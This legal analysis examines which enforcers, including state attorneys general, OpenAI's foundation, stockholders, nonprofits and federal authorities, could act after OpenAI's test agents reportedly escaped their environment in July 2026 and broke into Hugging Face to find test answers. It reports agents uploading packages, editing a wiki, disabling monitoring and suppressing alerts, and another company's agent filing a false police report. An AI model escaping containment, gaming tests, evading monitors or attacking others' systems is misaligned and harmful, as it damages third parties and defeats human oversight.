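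Petitioning an attorney general is usually cheaper than suing and gives petitioners more choice in what they request. The coalitions that petitioned in 2025 did not have to base their requests on the terms of a gift, and could ask for structural changes that Musk's claim did not cover. Petitioners can also send evidence from court cases to an office with the power to follow it up, as EyesOnOpenAI did during the Musk trial. But the office does not have to reply, and courts will not normally order it to sue.

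Users can sue OpenAI when it harms them. Someone who paid for ChatGPT because of a false statement about its safety could sue under California's consumer laws, which require a private claimant to have lost money or property. A family could sue over a death it blamed on the chatbot. These plaintiffs would need to prove that a statement was false or a product was harmful, which is easier than proving that OpenAI had failed to benefit humanity. They could also obtain documents about particular safety decisions, including the kind of evidence the judge kept out of Musk's trial. A campaign group with no such claim would have to wait for OpenAI to list on the stock market and sue as a stockholder.

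## The Hugging Face hack as a test of who acts

On 21 July 2026, about nine months after the restructuring closed, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing unreleased models as AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction. Hundreds of these agents escaped OpenAI's closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their tests. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack anyone.

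OpenAI also found out late. The attack took place on 9–13 July, according to Hugging Face logs cited in EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). Fifteen state attorneys general wrote in a letter to Altman (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) that OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organizations to unauthorized activity, Ruberry reported in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (2026).

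### Decisions the safety clause would cover

On safety and security issues, the safety clause lets the company's directors consider only the mission. Several of OpenAI's choices before the hack were such issues and would be hard to call ordinary business. OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards that restrict its released products, relied on a test environment that had gaps, and didn't watch the agents closely enough to notice when they got out.

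The pace of testing is harder to judge. The fifteen attorneys general cited press reports that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. Running fewer tests at a time would have made them easier to monitor but slowed the development of new products. If directors rejected that option because a later launch would reduce sales, they broke the clause.

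OpenAI could have taken some of the measures it adopted after the hack earlier. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it was isolating its test environments better, restricting internet access, tightening control of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and spending more computing power on monitoring. Chips that monitor agents cannot serve paying customers at the same time, so monitoring costs OpenAI revenue, which the directors must ignore. Pausing and resuming training were both safety decisions too. OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

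However, the clause binds directors, and engineers may have made most of the choices before the hack. If the company's board approved a testing schedule after hearing what a delay would cost, a claimant would have a good case. But if nobody asked the board about the test environment, the directors considered neither money nor the mission, and the clause does not clearly cover that failure of oversight.

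Earlier warnings could help a claimant show that the directors did face a choice. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. In May and June, for example, agents allegedly uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of software, and made about 17,000 edits to a wiki. Whether OpenAI ignored or missed these signs matters for the safety clause, because directors who never heard about the escapes could not have decided to let the tests continue despite them. If the directors did know, a claimant could try to prove that they let the tests continue for commercial reasons.

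### The foundation and its committee

The foundation could have stepped in through its committee or its board without having to prove anything. If the company had run a test without the committee's required approval, the foundation could also have sued for breach of contract.

It is unclear whether the July tests needed approval, because OpenAI has not published the committee's earlier practice. If the committee usually reviewed models just before release, it would not yet have reviewed these models, and the foundation's main safeguard would have applied only after the dangerous stage of development.

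Public accounts do not make clear what the committee did after the hack. The two formal delays that Kolter described came before the hack, and Christiano's appointment in September fulfilled an earlier promise. The training pause began sixteen days after his appointment. If he or the committee asked for the pause, that would be the best evidence so far that the foundation can restrain the company during development. However, Headwaters Wire attributes the pause only to OpenAI.

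California sued the foundation and the company on 16 November, which gave the foundation another reason to keep quiet. A committee report blaming the company's managers could help the state prove its case against both. The foundation's lawyers would probably advise it to investigate confidentially, which would protect its legal position but leave the public unable to tell whether it was supervising the company.

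### California's investigation and lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). California was not the first to subpoena OpenAI, judging by the headline of Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena, Bonta sued the foundation, the company and 100 unnamed defendants in San Francisco Superior Court.

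In the complaint, the California Attorney General attributes the attack to human decisions at OpenAI rather than to AI systems going rogue, the popular explanation. The Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, and blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. This argument matters legally because a court can hold a corporation responsible for such decisions.

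The first legal ground is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. According to Headwaters Wire, the state also alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for. To prove deception under this law, Bonta must show that the statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money. OpenAI could answer that the statements described its goals, or applied to released products rather than research.

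The second ground is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that many people share. It traditionally covered blocked roads and foul smoke, but California's courts have applied it to a wider range of company conduct. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous, and required them to pay into a fund for making homes safe. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. The California Attorney General's Office argued in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), its announcement of the suit, that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

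OpenAI has a reasonable reply to the nuisance claim. Lead paint stayed on people's walls, whereas the attack on Hugging Face ended in July and OpenAI has since strengthened its controls. The state therefore needs to show a continuing danger. Its best evidence is OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI also reported in early October, as Boone notes, that agents it was using internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

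California wants the court to stop the alleged nuisance, order OpenAI to change how it works and make it give up any profits from the practices. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The penalties are unlikely to worry OpenAI. The agents carried out about 17,600 actions during the attack, and even if a judge counted each one as a separate violation, the two named defendants would together owe $88 million, less than 1% of the $11 billion that OpenAI reportedly raised the same month. Any profits would be hard to calculate, because the attack came from a test of models that OpenAI was not yet selling. An order setting conditions for future tests would matter much more.

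Bonta's complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with his subpoena of 30 September, according to Headwaters Wire, and that it refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI did tell his office about the 80 or more losses of control, and it may have had legitimate reasons to redact some documents, for example to protect details of unfixed security weaknesses. But the state could not judge from a total alone how serious the incidents were or whether they had a common cause. The lawsuit helps because the state can now question witnesses and ask a judge to settle disputes over documents.

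Drew Pusateri, OpenAI's spokesperson, replied that the lawsuit appears to "single out" OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions or goals. These steps could persuade a judge to order fewer changes. The argument about other laboratories is weaker, since a company that misled the public can't excuse itself by showing that its competitors did the same. No court has ruled on the allegations.

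### Why Bonta did not rely on the mission

The lawsuit does not appear to enforce OpenAI's mission. The complaint's caption and opening paragraphs do not mention the charitable mission or the California agreement. The opening paragraphs call OpenAI "a leading artificial intelligence business" and argue that AI companies must develop their models safely "like any business". Charity law could still enter the case, because an unfair competition claim can be based on violations of other laws, but neither of the lawsuit's grounds depends on it.

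That is a striking choice for Attorney General Bonta, who said when he accepted the restructuring that the concessions he had won would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's statement, October 2025). He now alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety. If directors did that to benefit stockholders, they broke the safety clause, but Bonta uses the allegation mainly to explain why the hack was predictable. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico story, he said in September that he was watching whether AI companies complied with laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights. He did not mention charity law, but he was talking about the whole industry, and most AI companies are not controlled by a charity.

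The main advantage of ordinary laws is that they make the directors' beliefs about humanity much less important. A director's sincere fear of a reckless competitor could be a serious defense in a case about the mission, but it would not make a false statement about monitoring true. The state can win by showing that OpenAI did not do what it said, without asking a judge to define what benefits all of humanity.

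Ordinary laws also apply to the company directly, so by using them Bonta avoids disputes over Delaware law and over whether the California agreement binds the company. He also does not have to tell voters that the deal he negotiated has failed.

But laws against harm and deception do not require a company to pursue any particular purpose. If OpenAI contained its agents perfectly and described its tests honestly, California would have no case under them, even if its directors had chosen every test to maximize profit. OpenAI could also lose the lawsuit, buy a more secure test environment and keep the same directors, with the same incentives. Google and Meta have to obey these laws too, so if California uses nothing else, the public gets no extra protection from a charity's control of OpenAI.

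Naming the foundation as a defendant may give the state back some of what it has given up. In *Emery v. Visa* (2002), a California appeals court held that a defendant is not liable under the Unfair Competition Law merely because someone else broke it. The defendant must have taken part in the practice and controlled it. California would therefore have to show what the foundation itself did, which could mean obtaining the Safety and Security Committee's records and questioning its members.

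The foundation would face a dilemma in defending itself. It could say it had no real control over how the company tested its models, but OpenAI won both states' acceptance of the restructuring by promising that the nonprofit would stay in control. If the foundation said it did supervise the tests, it would have to explain why it had not stopped them. Either answer could help Bonta in a later charity case, which he kept the right to bring when he signed the California agreement. OpenAI might object that he should have brought all his claims together. He could reply that the present lawsuit protects the public from harm, while a charity case would protect the foundation's assets and purpose.

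A settlement could also address the mission. For example, California could ask OpenAI to get the committee's approval before testing a model without its usual safeguards. That requirement would close the possible gap in the committee's powers before a model is released, and a court could enforce it as an order.

### Delaware's attorney general

For a charity claim, Jennings would need evidence about the foundation's directors as well as the company's tests. She could try to show that the committee received reports of escaping agents and did nothing, or that it never arranged to receive such reports.

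She and Bonta already had a basis for a claim of this kind. In their joint letter about deaths linked to ChatGPT, they told OpenAI to ensure AI's safe deployment "proactively and transparently", according to Value the Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*. OpenAI could answer that it had not deployed the July models, which were still in testing. That would be a weak answer, because the agents were able to attack another company's live systems.

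News accounts of California's suit mention no similar case in Delaware, although a confidential inquiry would not appear in them. Jennings did not sign the letter from the fifteen attorneys general, but they are all Republicans and she is a Democrat, so the missing signature is weak evidence of her view of the hack. She may lose little by waiting, since California's lawsuit could produce the evidence she would need.

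### Stockholders

A stockholder with evidence that the company's directors had considered money when deciding about the tests could have claimed that they broke the safety clause. A stockholder could also have brought an oversight claim like the one against Boeing's directors. OpenAI had a framework, monitoring staff and a committee, so it would be hard to show that the directors had no system for learning about dangers. The alleged incidents in May and June could support a claim that the directors ignored warnings, but only if someone told the board about the incidents.

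A records request would be the sensible first step. A detailed complaint from a state attorney general should justify one. The minutes might show whether the board discussed the test environment before July and what it heard about the cost of the September pause.

The accounts of California's lawsuit mention no stockholder case. A records request usually stays private unless the company refuses it, so small stockholders may be doing more than the public can see. Despite the hack, OpenAI's reported valuation rose by almost half between May and November. Investors who have gained that much would struggle to show that the directors' carelessness has so far lost them money.

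### Nonprofits that went to court

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), whose staff had helped write Not For Private Gain's review of OpenAI's compliance, was the first nonprofit to sue over the hack. On 29 September it sued both the foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing others to access them, without permission. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants the court to prevent a repeat. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

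LASST also relies on a state law that took effect in January 2026. It bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes the most obvious excuse for the hack, but LASST must still show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI could argue that it knew its agents were dangerous but did not know they were attacking anyone, since it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face.

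On 12 November four more nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI businesses under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes incidents at several companies. It says, for example, that an AI agent sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia, and its sources attribute the incident to an Anthropic model. These alleged incidents at other companies give some support to OpenAI's objection that California has singled it out.

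Unlike Bonta, private groups must have lost money or property before they can sue under the Unfair Competition Law. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this requirement if a business practice threatens its existing work and it spends staff time responding. The cost of preparing the lawsuit does not count. A group that had already been advising people on AI security might qualify, but one that merely objected to the hack would not. Groups that qualify can win an injunction but not civil penalties.

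These plaintiffs know the arguments about OpenAI's mission well, since Public Citizen and Tyler Whitmer of LASST, a lawyer for the four groups, had both campaigned over it. But when they sued over the hack, they relied on laws that also apply to companies with no charitable mission. They had little choice, since the public has no right to enforce the mission. Musk could not have enforced it in this case either, because the terms he claimed for his gifts did not cover safe testing.

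### Other states, SB 53 and federal authorities

Officials in other states responded to the hack sooner than California did. In their letter of 3 August, the fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They asked it to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show it could run them safely. The letter could not compel OpenAI to stop, but it put the company on notice to preserve eleven categories of documents, including employees' recommendations for extra safeguards and records of how it oversaw its tests. Courts can penalize a company that destroys evidence after such a warning. The documents would also be valuable in a case about the safety clause.

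Florida sued the foundation, the company and Altman personally in June, before the hack, over ChatGPT's effects on users. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two for product liability and one for public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI and Altman put speed and commercial gain ahead of users' safety. Eight more states sued in October over similar harms. Like Bonta, these officials describe conduct that could violate the mission, but they ask the courts to decide whether OpenAI's product was dangerous and its advertising false.

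SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, comes closer to enforcing what OpenAI has promised. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and the maximum per violation is 400 times what Bonta is seeking now. His allegation that OpenAI ignored its Preparedness Framework resembles an SB 53 claim, but the complaint's caption does not cite that law.

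The word "catastrophic" is likely to be the difficulty, because SB 53 mainly concerns risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The state would have to show that the neglected monitoring was part of the framework for managing those risks, not just a general security policy. A developer also writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The state can use SB 53 to hold the company to a careful framework, but the law does not require the directors to put the mission ahead of profit when they write one.

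Federal authorities can also act without considering the mission. Hugging Face reported the hack to the FBI, but federal hacking law generally requires intentional access, so a prosecutor would have trouble convicting a company whose agents acted without its knowledge. Congress has looked at the broader problem. According to Johnson, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. Lawmakers could respond with industry-wide testing rules, which would protect the public even if OpenAI's directors cared only about profit.

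| Enforcer | Available claim or power | Action taken over the hack |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation and its committee | Halting releases; requiring safety measures; replacing directors; suing under its contracts | Role in the company's response is unclear; now a defendant |
| California's attorney general | Charity law; the California agreement; SB 53; unfair competition and nuisance laws | Investigated, served subpoenas and sued under unfair competition and nuisance laws |
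| Delaware's attorney general | Charity law, supported by the Delaware statement | No case mentioned in accounts of California's suit; any inquiry may be confidential |
| Stockholders | Safety clause; failure of oversight; requests for records | No case mentioned in accounts of California's suit; requests may be private |
| Nonprofits | Computer crime and unfair competition laws, if they have standing | LASST sued in September; four others sued in November |
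| Other states | Consumer protection and data privacy laws | Fifteen demanded that OpenAI preserve records and stop such tests; the suits by Florida and eight others concern ChatGPT |
| Federal authorities | Computer crime law; new legislation | Hugging Face reported the hack to the FBI; Congress heard testimony on how companies monitor their models |
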